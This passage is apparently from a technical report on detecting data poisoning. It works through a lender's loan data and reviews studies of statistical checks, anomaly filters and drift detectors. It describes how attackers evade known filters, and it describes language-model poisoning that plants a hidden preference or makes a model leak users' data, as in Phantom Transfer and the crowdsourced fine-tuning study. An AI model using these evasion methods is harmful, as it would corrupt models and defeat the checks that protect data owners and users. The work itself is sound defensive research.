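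*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to monitor software that screens online comments. One monitor compares the overall distribution of short character sequences with a reference. Others track narrower measures, such as the share of comments that attack people's identity or the share of all comments that are harmful and missed by the software. The narrower monitors detected changes that the overall comparison missed. The data contained natural drift, not poison, but a large batch dilutes a small change in the same way whatever its cause. The system responds when any one monitor passes its threshold, so each added monitor increases the chance of a false alarm.

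For an overall false alarm rate of 1%, the Bonferroni correction gives these requirements:

| Number of tests | z needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.8 |

The broker with a z of 5.6 would still be flagged in a search of all 500 brokers. For very rare features, the lender can count copies. If a feature occurs an average of 0.01 times per clean batch, one copy is enough for an alarm when the lender tests only that feature. If the lender searches a million equally rare features, it needs four copies, still far fewer than 250, so the number of tests alone does not make the search hopeless.

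New but harmless features create a larger burden. The calculation assumes that clean records are independent and that rare features keep the same probability from month to month. But if one of the lender's brokers advertises loans of exactly $12,340, dozens of clients may ask for that amount. New text also contains the names of people and products that did not exist when someone vetted the reference, often thousands of times each. A broad search flags all of these, and someone has to examine them.

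A search also covers only the features that the lender includes, so an attacker who knows what the lender searches for can choose a trigger that the search doesn't cover. A backdoor can use a combination of values that are each common on their own, such as an income band, a number of years in the job and a particular broker. Fifty yes-or-no columns have about 68 million possible combinations of five answers. The lender would need a z of only about 6.4 to flag one, but many combinations would be so rare that the lender couldn't estimate their usual frequency from the reference data.

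### Is effective poisoning always detectable?

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that an attack cannot be both effective and undetectable. Their proof covers attacks that use a trigger on data sorted into a fixed number of classes, and it relies on *exchangeability*. If the result held for every batch, even a very small amount of poison would be detectable once it was effective.

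A sequence of records is exchangeable if every order of the same records is equally probable. Independent records from one distribution are exchangeable. A steady rise in defaults breaks exchangeability, because records with defaults are more likely to be near the end.

Exchangeability makes *conformal prediction* possible. This method gives each possible label for an input a p-value based on how unusual that label looks compared with labelled examples from the same source. The labels with p-values above a threshold form the *prediction set*. If the threshold is 0.05 and the new example is exchangeable with the others, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

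The *Conformal Separability Test* compares the prediction sets of two models:

1. Train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data.
2. For a test input, calculate each label's p-value under both models.
3. Keep the smaller of the two p-values for each label.
4. Take the largest of those values, and flag the input if it is no higher than the threshold.

An input is flagged when no label is plausible under both models. Suppose a risky applicant asks for $17,077. The clean model gives "default" a p-value of 0.60 and "repaid" 0.02, while the poisoned model gives them 0.01 and 0.70. The smaller p-value is 0.01 for "default" and 0.02 for "repaid". The result is the larger of these two, 0.02, so the lender would flag the application at a threshold of 0.05.

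Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if both datasets are exchangeable and independent of each other, the test flags an input with probability at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, at a threshold of 0.05. They define an effective attack as one in which the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model and is the only plausible label under the poisoned one. In such an attack, the two models' prediction sets have no label in common, so the test always flags the input.

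The second part follows almost directly from the definition. An attack can change the poisoned model's preferred label while the correct label's p-value stays above the threshold. Such an attack does what the attacker wants but is not effective in the theorem's sense.

The independence assumption in the first part is also too strong. The two sequences of records end with the same random test input, so they can't be independent. A poisoned copy of a clean dataset isn't independent of the original either. But the limit on false alarms barely depends on this assumption. If each prediction set misses the true label at most 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it is at most 10%, whether or not they are independent.

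Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. They trained one model on clean images and another on a copy in which some images carried a small patch and a false label. They then applied the test to new images, 500 with the patch and 500 without. The table gives their results for a threshold of 0.05.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Attack succeeds | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
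|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 68.95% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.57% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.81% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.54% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.77% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.57% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test generally became more sensitive as the attack became more successful, as the theory predicts, and it flagged very few clean images. But an attack on GTSRB with 0.01% poison succeeded on about 88% of patched images, and the test missed 27.5% of them. Since the attack failed on about 12%, at least roughly 15% must have been misclassified as the attacker intended without being detected. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the test missed 43.8%.

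The smallest shares also understate how many poisoned images the model trains on. Esfandiari and colleagues poisoned a new random selection of images in each pass through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 0.002% is one image per pass, but over 200 passes the model could train on up to 200 different poisoned images. An attacker who alters a stored dataset once could not change which images are poisoned from pass to pass.

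The test is hard for the lender to use mainly because it examines single inputs, and the patched images already contained the trigger. The lender usually doesn't know the trigger when it decides whether to admit a batch, and the clean and poisoned models would nearly always agree on ordinary reference loans. The test could be more useful after training, as a check on each new application, but only if the lender kept a clean model to compare with.

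Natural drift also breaks exchangeability, so it can trigger the test. Suppose a large factory closes and its workers begin to default on their loans. A model trained on older loans predicts repayment for them, while a model trained on the new batch predicts default. If each model is confident enough, no label is plausible under both, and the lender flags honest applicants. The low false alarm rates in the experiments don't cover this case, because the two training sets differed only in the poison.

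Poison doesn't have to disturb the order of a batch. If every record is drawn independently from the same mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, the batch on its own is exchangeable, and only a comparison with clean data can reveal the poison. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data this comparison needs, and whether an attacker could make poisoned records follow exactly the same distribution as clean ones.

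## When the attacker knows the test

The detection rates in the previous section assume that the attacker does not adapt the poison to the test. But a test reduces thousands of records to one number, and very different batches can produce the same number. Natural changes seldom produce such a match, while an attacker who knows the formula can create one deliberately. If the lender compared only average incomes, a broker could raise some incomes and lower others by the same total, leaving the average unchanged.

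### A test that misses an obvious difference

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the Mann–Whitney test, which works as follows:

1. Pool the two samples, sort all the values and rank them. Equal values share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of one sample, which has n values, and call the sum R.
3. Calculate U = R − n(n + 1)/2.

If there are no ties, U is the number of pairs, one value from each sample, in which the first sample's value is larger. If both samples come from the same distribution, each should have the larger value in about half of the pairs. The p-value is the probability that two such samples would give a split at least as extreme as the observed one.

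Cheng and colleagues drew a million values from a bell curve centred on 0 and compared them with a million values that were all either −15 or 15. The test gave a p-value of 0.99, although the two samples have almost nothing in common. Nearly every value from the bell curve lies between −15 and 15, so when values from the two samples are compared, −15 is almost always the lower value and 15 is almost always the higher one, and these results balance.

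The figure of 0.99 is partly luck, because random draws rarely contain exactly as many values of −15 as of 15. Even so, at a threshold of 0.01, the test would miss the difference in about 96% of repetitions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect it every time, because half of the second sample lies below almost all of the first. But an attacker who knew the lender used that test would look for a different weakness.

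### Adding a secret key

Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to keep part of the calculation secret:

1. Choose several random polynomials, such as x⁴ − x² + x, and replace them before every use of the test.
2. Apply each polynomial to every value in the batch and in the reference.
3. Run the Mann–Whitney test on each pair of transformed samples.
4. Combine the p-values, and reject the batch if the result is close to 0.

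Suppose one of the polynomials is x². It turns both −15 and 15 into 225, while a typical clean value such as 3 becomes 9. All the false values now rank above nearly all the clean ones, and the p-value is practically 0. The attacker doesn't know the polynomials, so he can't predict how his values will rank.

For the last step Cheng and colleagues use *Stouffer's method*. It converts each p-value pᵢ into zᵢ, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share pᵢ of the curve below it. With ℓ polynomials, the combined figure is

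Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_ℓ) / √ℓ

which the owner converts back into a p-value. Nine p-values of 0.10 are weak evidence separately, but each gives a z of −1.28, so Z is −3.84 and the combined p-value is 0.00006. (The paper's appendix divides by ℓ instead of √ℓ. That must be a slip, because the result would not have the standard bell curve that the method needs.)

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the tests are independent, but all the polynomials act on the same records. In the extreme case, if nine p-values were always identical, a threshold of 0.01 would flag 22% of clean batches. The lender can avoid this by running a permutation test on Z with the same polynomials throughout.

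In the simulations, clean values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each of the attacker's values was either −q or q, with q set to 3, 2, 1 or 0.5. Each sample had 50 records. Cheng and colleagues applied nine polynomials of degree four or less and ran each setting 1,000 times. The combined p-values stayed close to 0 for the attacker's samples, and clean samples did not seem to be affected much. The paper shows these results as graphs and gives no detection or false alarm rates.

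Cheng and colleagues also describe a problem they call saturation. False values very far from the centre remain at the extremes after the transformation. A polynomial of odd degree, such as x³, leaves them at opposite ends, where they still balance, while one of even degree moves them to the same end, where the test always detects them. Each p-value is therefore either very high or very low. In Stouffer's method, high p-values offset low ones, so five p-values of 0.99 outweigh one of 10⁻²⁰. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner must choose the functions carefully. The lender could also use the smallest p-value with a Bonferroni correction, because high p-values would not offset it.

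The key in the simulations was also very small. Every coefficient was −1, 0 or 1, and a rank test gives the same result if the owner adds a constant to a polynomial or reverses the polynomial's sign. That leaves only 39 different tests, so an attacker could check a batch against all of them. A practical key would need far more possible values.

Cheng and colleagues warn that their scheme assumes the attacker can't use the model until training has finished. An attacker who can alternate between submitting data and observing the model may be able to infer whether it learned from his records. The lender's brokers can do this because they see every month which of their clients get a loan. Changing the polynomials each month stops a broker from working out the current key, but over time he may still learn what kinds of records tend to pass.

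### What the key does not protect

These experiments are limited in three ways that matter to the lender. They cover only one variable, the samples contain only poison, and the attacker prepared for the ordinary test but not the keyed one.

The broker's income swaps leave the income column's set of values unchanged, so no polynomial of income alone can reveal them. Keeping the polynomials secret doesn't help if the test checks each column separately, and associative poisoning would pass such a test for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues mention that an owner could use a multidimensional test instead of Mann–Whitney, but they don't try one. The lender could apply its secret polynomials to random weighted sums of several columns, which would respond to some changes in the relationships between columns.

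A key doesn't solve the problem of small amounts of poison either, because a small poisoned share can change a batch only slightly, whether or not the attacker knows what the lender will examine. The key does make it harder for him to hide a large change.

### Filters that learn from trusted records

Another approach is to examine records one at a time and remove those that look unlike trusted ones. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, noticed that the most damaging attacks of the time were designed to do as much harm as possible with each record, without accounting for detection. This pushed the poisoned records far from genuine ones.

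The filter compares each new record with a small set of trusted records that have the same label. In one version, a record's score is its distance from the fifth-nearest of these trusted records. The owner also scores the trusted records and removes every new record that scores higher than 99% of them.

Paudice and colleagues tested the filter on a spam dataset and on images of the digits 1 and 7. The table shows the share of test cases that a simple classifier got wrong when the attacker added poison equal to 20% of the training data.

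| Dataset | No poison | Poison, no filter | Poison, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Digits | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter removed almost all the harm in the spam dataset and most of it in the digit dataset. But in both cases the trusted set was as large as the training set (200 emails and 800 images), and few owners could vet that much data.

Flipped labels were harder to find. With 20% of the spam data poisoned this way, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one, so filtering undid less than half of the damage. Label flipping was the weaker attack on an undefended model but the stronger one on a model with a filter. Paudice and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between an attack's damage and how easy it is to detect, and that researchers should consider both when designing attacks to test defences.

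### Attacks that stay within the filter's limits

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already asked how much harm is possible when the attacker knows everything about a filter. They assume full knowledge because a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system, and security specialists consider it poor practice to rely on hiding them. (A secret key is a different matter, because the owner can publish the method and replace the key.)

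Their filter removes records that lie too far from the centre of their class, and it knows the true centres, so poison can't influence it. For any model, they calculate

average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss of any record that passes the filter

where ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. The lowest value that any model achieves is an approximate upper limit on the loss of the model that the owner ends up with, whatever the attacker does. The limit relies on two assumptions: that the model performs about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the filter doesn't discard much useful clean data.

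The results depended heavily on the dataset. On the digits 1 and 7 and on a set of dog and fish photographs, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews from the website IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the very large number of irrelevant features in the reviews, which let the attacker do harm without moving far from the centre.

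They also tested a filter that estimates the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error on the digits rose to 40%, far above the 7% limit for the filter that used the true centres. This result strongly supports using a fixed trusted reference. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows the filter but cannot alter the clean data behind it, as would be the case for a lender with such a reference.

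In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended this work to five common filters. They treated the filters' rules as constraints and searched for the most harmful records that still satisfied them. With 3% poison, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and error on the IMDB reviews rose from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks they tried got past the same filters. An owner who had tested a filter only on those older attacks would have trusted it far too much.

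The five filters learned what was normal from clean and poisoned data together, and some attacks exploited this. For example, a filter that removes isolated records won't remove poisoned records that resemble one another. The lender could prevent this by measuring distances only to trusted records. That would not protect the filters based on distance from the centre of a class, because 3% poison barely moves the centre. Koh and colleagues prepared effective attacks against these filters using limits calculated from clean data alone.

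They also changed the loss function or the training procedure after the attacker had prepared the poison, so that the attacker had wrong information about the model. Most filters gained little from this, but one that removes records the model fits badly then reduced the damage significantly. To pass that filter, an attacker has to predict what the model will learn, so a lender that uses it gets some protection from keeping the model's details private.

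### Poison that looks ordinary

In these studies the attacker knows the defence. *Phantom Transfer*, first published in February 2026 and revised since, also tests defenders who know the attack. The attack trains a language model to favour a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, using examples with no obvious reference to it.

The main experiments compare six treatments of the data. One removes 10% of the examples at random, as a baseline. Two filter by word frequency and two use a language model as a judge, with an uninformed and an informed version of each. The informed word filter compares the dataset with its clean copy, and the informed judge receives a description of the attack and its target. In the sixth, a language model rewrites every answer. The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini named the chosen subject as their favourite after training on the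 treated data, averaged over four subjects.

| Treatment | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 57% | 60% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 56% | 63% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | Not given | 60% | 61% |
| Judge, uninformed | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | 59% | 54% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | Not given | 52% | 50% |
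| Rewriting | None | None | 39% | 33% |

Models trained on clean data almost never named these subjects. The uninformed word filter flagged poisoned examples hardly more often than clean ones, and the uninformed judge flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. Yet both found every poisoned example in a dataset with a conventional backdoor triggered by a strange word. Rewriting helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests, but it didn't stop the attack. GPT-4.1 Mini even named the United Kingdom more often after rewriting than before.

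The judge did poorly partly because the attackers had screened the poisoned data with the same language model before releasing it. An owner with a different judge might find more, although the paper's other filters also did badly. Four methods that look for unusual embeddings still left GPT-4.1 Mini naming the subject between 30% and 82% of the time.

Another result suggests that comparing whole batches might work better than filtering. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison sorted examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. As a filter, it stopped only one of the four attacks. But over 2,000 examples, 30% accuracy would be about 11 standard deviations above guessing, so the groups clearly differ even though single examples are hard to classify. Some of that accuracy may come from telling the four kinds of poison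 apart, rather than clean from poisoned. The poisoned datasets also contained no clean examples, and the comparison again relied on clean data that differed in no other way. *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining audits of whole distributions with records of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea found that filters can fail even when the attacker makes no special effort to evade them. The attacker adds examples to a dataset that a company collects from its users, and these examples make the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other users contributed. With 50 such examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of those questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without them.

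Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics and tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. They applied each detector to the questions, the answers and both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. They report F1, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of poisoned examples found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

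A detector applied to the answers had the best F1, 0.378. It found 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. Five of the ten combinations found no poison. The judge, which assessed the quality and safety of each example, found 4% of the poisoned examples.

None of these methods compared the batch with a trusted reference. The poisoned examples shared a form of request, so counting how often each form occurs in the batch and in vetted data might have exposed them. The filters couldn't fully use this repetition because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running them. An attacker who expected this check could vary the wording.

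### How much a known check still limits

A check can remain useful after the attacker learns about it. Suppose the lender counts low earners with large loans, expects 5 a month, and flags any batch with 12 or more. If clean counts vary only by chance, about one clean month in 180 triggers an alarm. A broker who knows the limit still can't control how many such loans the other brokers bring in. If he adds three false ones a month, the chance of an alarm rises to about 11% each month, or 76% over a year. Without the check, he could add a hundred a month. Knowing the limit helps him only if he settles for much less poison, which may be too little for his purpose.

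Checks that reduce a column to one summary, such as an average or a Mann–Whitney statistic, lose the most effectiveness when the broker knows the test, because he can change many records while keeping the summary constant. A filter with fixed limits for each record still provides the protection of those limits, which was a lot for the handwritten digits and little for the film reviews. The lender can estimate this protection in advance by assuming that the broker knows the limits and calculating the most damage he could do.

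A random audit works almost as well when the attacker knows about it. The broker may know that the lender will compare 200 incomes with tax returns, but not which 200, because the lender draws them after the broker has submitted his records.

A secret key or a private model falls between these cases because it becomes less useful as brokers learn from the lender's decisions. Brokers can also learn from reviews. If the lender requests tax returns only for loans that raise an alarm, brokers will soon know which loans those are. The lender can make this harder by requesting tax returns for some randomly chosen loans at the same time.

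## Telling poison from natural drift

A comparison can show the lender that a new batch differs from the trusted historical data, but the right response depends on the cause. The lender should train on the new records if its customers really have changed, and exclude them if someone has falsified the data.

### When drift and poison look identical

Suppose an attacker can give a batch exactly the same distribution of records that a natural change in the lender's customers would produce. Any test that uses only the records will then flag poisoned batches exactly as often as drifted ones. A test that catches 80% of these attacks also raises a false alarm on 80% of the drifted batches, and a better test or a larger batch doesn't help. If drift was nine times as likely as an attack before the lender saw the batch, it is still nine times as likely afterwards.

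This argument assumes that the attacker can match the drift and that the lender looks only at the records. Neither assumption always holds.

To match a drift, an attacker has to control enough of the data. Let P be the clean distribution, D the drifted one and ε the poisoned share. An attacker who inserts records needs them to follow the distribution

Q = (D − (1 − ε)P) / ε

which is impossible if any value of Q would be negative. Suppose a weaker economy would move 2% of applicants from the highest income band to the lowest. The table shows how an attacker could imitate this in a batch of 10,000.

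| Income band | Before drift | After drift | Clean records | Inserted records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 or more | 50% | 48% | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |
| $30,000 to $59,999 | 30% | 30% | 2,880 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Under $30,000 | 20% | 22% | 1,920 | 280 | 2,200 |

An attacker would have to insert at least 400 records to lower the share of high earners enough to explain the shift. If the attacker could alter existing records, changing 200 would be enough. A broker who supplies only 100 loans a month can do neither, so the size of a shift can rule out a small source acting alone.

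To pass poison off as natural drift, the attacker also has to match the whole record, including the combinations of values that real drift would produce. Many attackers have no reason to try. The broker who wants a backdoor, for example, needs loan amounts ending in 77, even if they look odd. But an odd pattern can have a harmless cause, such as an advertisement for loans of one exact amount, so a lender that finds the pattern suspicious is relying on its knowledge of borrowers as well as on the test.

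The other assumption fails once the lender checks data from outside the batch. Recorded incomes will match tax returns if applicants really earn less, but not if a broker made the figures up. To tell drift from poison, the lender needs evidence that would differ between the two and that the attacker cannot also falsify.

### Sudden and gradual changes

The speed of a change is a convenient clue because the lender can measure it without collecting new data. The May 2025 guidance by the NSA and its partner agencies, also published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), recommends using it. The guidance says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly. This advice is about monitoring a system in use, but the lender could apply the same reasoning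 to its batches.

However, one of the guidance's own examples of drift is abrupt. When a data pipeline switches from miles to kilometres, every distance becomes 1.609 times as large overnight. Another example is a company merger, which can trigger false alarms in a security system by changing how staff use data. Performance figures can also drop suddenly for harmless reasons, as R² did when the lender stopped making its smallest and largest loans.

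A change from miles to kilometres is easy to confirm. If the owner divides every distance in the new batch by 1.609, the distribution should match the reference again, which would not happen if an attacker had altered a few records.

Other abrupt changes are harder to explain, and most of them may be harmless. Suppose, as before, that 1 batch in 200 is poisoned and that poison always causes an abrupt change. If 1 batch in 20 changes abruptly for a harmless reason, such as new software or a new type of loan, only 1 in 11 abrupt changes is an attack.

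Treating gradual change as harmless is riskier, because an attacker can work slowly. Suppose the average income moves by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and the lender raises an alarm at a difference of 0.1.

| Month | Difference from the previous month | Difference from a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 (alarm) |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.48 (alarm) |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.96 (alarm) |

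If the lender replaces its reference every month, it never raises an alarm, even though incomes shift by 0.96 standard deviations over the year. With a fixed reference, it raises an alarm in month two, but neither this method nor a CUSUM rule can distinguish drift from an attack.

The table leaves out random sampling variation. With 10,000 loans a month, the difference between consecutive months has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the monthly comparison would actually raise about one alarm a year. An attacker who moved the average by only 0.05 a month would almost certainly trigger no alarms, and would still shift it by 0.60 in a year.

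The attacker also needs more poison every month. If each false income is wrong by four standard deviations, a shift of 0.08 requires 2% of the batch to be false, but a shift of 0.96 requires 24%. A broker who supplies 2% of the loans could start such a shift but could continue it only by making his false incomes more extreme each month.

### How far gradual poisoning can go

Much of the research on this problem concerns detectors that learn what normal network traffic or machinery looks like. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that attackers who added moderate amounts of poisoned data could substantially improve their chances of evading a network detector based on principal component analysis.

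The amount of poison needed depends on how quickly the detector discards old data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines detectors that compare new records with the average of past ones. It cites an earlier result by Nelson and Joseph that if such a detector keeps all past data, the number of poisoned records needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift in the average.

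A short calculation shows why. Suppose the detector accepts any record within a distance r of the current average, and the attacker places every record just inside that limit. If the detector already has n records, the first poisoned one moves the average by r/(n + 1), and each later one moves it slightly less. After k poisoned records, the average has moved by about

r × ln( (n + k) / n )

so a shift of D takes about n × (e^(D/r) − 1) records. Now suppose the detector gives every new record a weight of 1/n, so that old records gradually fade. Each poisoned record then moves the average by r/n, and a shift of D takes only n × D/r records. For n = 10,000:

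| Shift | Detector remembers everything | Old records fade |
|---|---|---|
| r | About 17,200 | 10,000 |
| 2r | About 63,900 | 20,000 |
| 3r | About 190,900 | 30,000 |

An anomaly detector that keeps all past data is better protected against poisoning, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* points out that anomaly detectors usually work in changing environments and need regular retraining. A detector that adapts quickly to drift is also easier for an attacker to shift with poisoned data.

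These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new records. If the attacker supplies only a share ε and the clean records keep their original average, the clean records pull the detector's average back toward it. If the detector gives old records less and less weight, its average settles at a shift of about εr/(1 − ε). An attacker who supplies a tenth of the new records can therefore never shift it by more than r/9.

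*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial control systems. The detectors used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal signals but reconstruct unusual ones poorly. The poisoned signals moved in small steps from the normal signal to the one the attacker wanted to hide. In tests with artificial signals, the poisoning worked for some attacks, but larger attacks always triggered an alert, either on the poison or on a clean validation sample.

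The alerts on clean data are another reason to test each new model on old, trusted loans, although real drift can also make a model fit those loans worse.

### Attacks that imitate drift

Some systems respond to drift by automatically replacing the old model with one trained on recent data, which an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses the term *adversarial concept drift* for false data that simulate a change in the world. Such data can make a system adapt when nothing has changed, or slow its adaptation to a real change by contradicting it. They can also waste the time of experts who label unusual records.

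Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted records, such as ones with flipped labels. The researchers expect these records to interfere with adaptation to real drift without causing a false drift alarm. In a *concept-based* attack, the poisoned records form a coherent group that looks like a new pattern in the data. The attacker must know more about the real data, but the attack can evade filters that look for isolated outliers and can cause false drift alarms.

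Their detector uses a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input. It works in four steps:

1. Reconstruct each new record and its label, and measure the error.
2. Average the errors over a small batch of 25 to 100 records.
3. Calculate the trend in this average over recent batches.
4. Test whether the earlier trend helps to predict the new one, and signal drift if it doesn't.

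Two additions are meant to stop poison from corrupting the detector as it learns. One limits the influence of extreme records on each update, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the detector with five others on 12 data streams. They simulated instance-based attacks by giving 5% to 25% of the records random false labels, and concept-based attacks by inserting 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 records. They then measured how well a classifier performed when each detector triggered its updates.

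| Detector | Average score, instance-based attacks | Average score, concept-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Korycki and Krawczyk's | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Best-ranked existing detector | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The paper's formula defines the score as the share of performance lost to poison, but the paper treats higher scores as better. The reported scores may therefore be the share that remained.

The new detector came first on every stream, but the experiments don't contradict the argument about identical distributions. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes increasingly common in the data, while poison comes and goes and makes up only a small share. An attacker who steadily increased the poison would violate that assumption. The detector might also ignore a real change that affects only a few customers. Random false labels don't test how it handles an attacker who copies a plausible drift.

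Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned samples. They used network traffic from Internet of Things devices and classifiers that learn from one sample at a time. They poisoned samples either by replacing labels at random or by adding noise to the features. The drift detector they analysed most closely, EDDM, tracks the distance between a classifier's consecutive errors.

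They reported six runs with noise in which any alarm coincided with a poisoned sample, and each had only one such alarm. Of these runs, the one with the most alarms had 24. With false labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. Alarms were also common in unpoisoned runs, and their number varied widely. Two such runs with the same type of classifier produced 2 and 13 alarms.

The overlap figures are hard to interpret. In the run with 24 alarms, 40% of the training samples were poisoned, so about 10 alarms should have coincided with poison by chance. The paper also reports alarms but no overlap for false labels when the attacker had altered every training sample. The alarm and poison positions may refer to different parts of the data. The alarms in unpoisoned runs are better evidence for the paper's conclusion that drift is not proof of poisoning.

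### Learning from the most unusual samples

An admission check treats unusual records as suspicious, but those records may be the most useful for keeping a model up to date. This conflict is acute in malware detection because both malicious and harmless software keep changing. Analysts can't examine every new file, so they may use a drift detector to pick the most unusual ones to label and add to the training data.

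Retraining on the most unusual loans would concentrate the poison in the lender's training data. After 100 income swaps, about 100 false records show low earners with large loans. If they all rank among the 500 most unusual loans and the lender retrains on those 500, at least 20% of the new training data will be false, compared with 2% of the batch. The lender shouldn't train on these loans until it has audited them.

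*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attackers who face both a malware classifier and a drift detector. In most of its experiments, analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files. The attacker needs poison that looks unusual enough to enter the training data and a later malicious file that looks ordinary enough to avoid inspection.

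Adding more poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful. Against the classifier alone, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time at every amount of poison tested. But some drift detectors, once retrained on more poison, treated files with the attacker's trigger as more unusual. This happened with detectors based on one type of neural network, so owners can't rely on it in general. The experiments assumed that every file added during retraining was poisoned, whereas a real system would add honest files too.

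In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tested whether a model responds differently to drifted and poisoned samples. They replaced some of a sample's most important features with values from another sample and measured the change in the model's output. If the sample contains a backdoor trigger, the replacement may destroy it, and the output should change sharply.

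They tested this on models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. To represent drift, they left one application, such as Gmail, out of the training data. With 100 features replaced, the output changed by about 225% on average for poisoned samples, 150% for the unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for other clean traffic. In a second experiment on Android software, the output again changed most for poisoned samples, followed by drifted samples.

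Methods designed for only one of these problems did worse. DUBIOUS, which detects poisoned samples, found 96% of them in the network data, but its error rate was 32%, mostly because it flagged harmless traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. CADE, a drift detector, could not reliably separate drifted samples from poisoned ones in the Android data.

Yudin and colleagues distinguish poison from natural drift using a model that has already learned the backdoor. The lender's vetted model has not learned one, so the lender would have to train a trial model on the batch and use that instead. Even then, the method looks for triggers, so it would miss falsified outcomes that have none.

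### Sources, outcomes and events

Most of the evidence that separates drift from poison comes from outside the batch, and source records are often the easiest to get. The guidance recommends logging where data come from and what happens to them in a signed ledger that allows additions but no changes to earlier entries. If 100 loans went from "defaulted" to "repaid" under one employee's account, the ledger would show those changes. It can't reveal an income that was false when first recorded, and neither can a hash.

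The lender can also check whether independent sources agree. Suppose the average income in a batch is 0.08 standard deviations too high, and each of 100 brokers supplied 100 loans. One broker's average has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations.

| Brokers with changed incomes | Shift at each of them | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 80 |

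A general change in the economy would slightly shift most brokers' records, while a dishonest broker would have to change his own by a huge amount. If incomes have a standard deviation of $35,000, he would have to overstate each client's income by $280,000.

A change that appears in every broker's records isn't proof of natural drift. An attacker inside the lender's database could alter all the records, and brokers who use the same software can all make the same mistake. A change at one broker doesn't prove fraud either, because a local employer may have closed.

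For data collected from the web, the guidance suggests a similar comparison. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. But this also excludes genuine material that appears only once.

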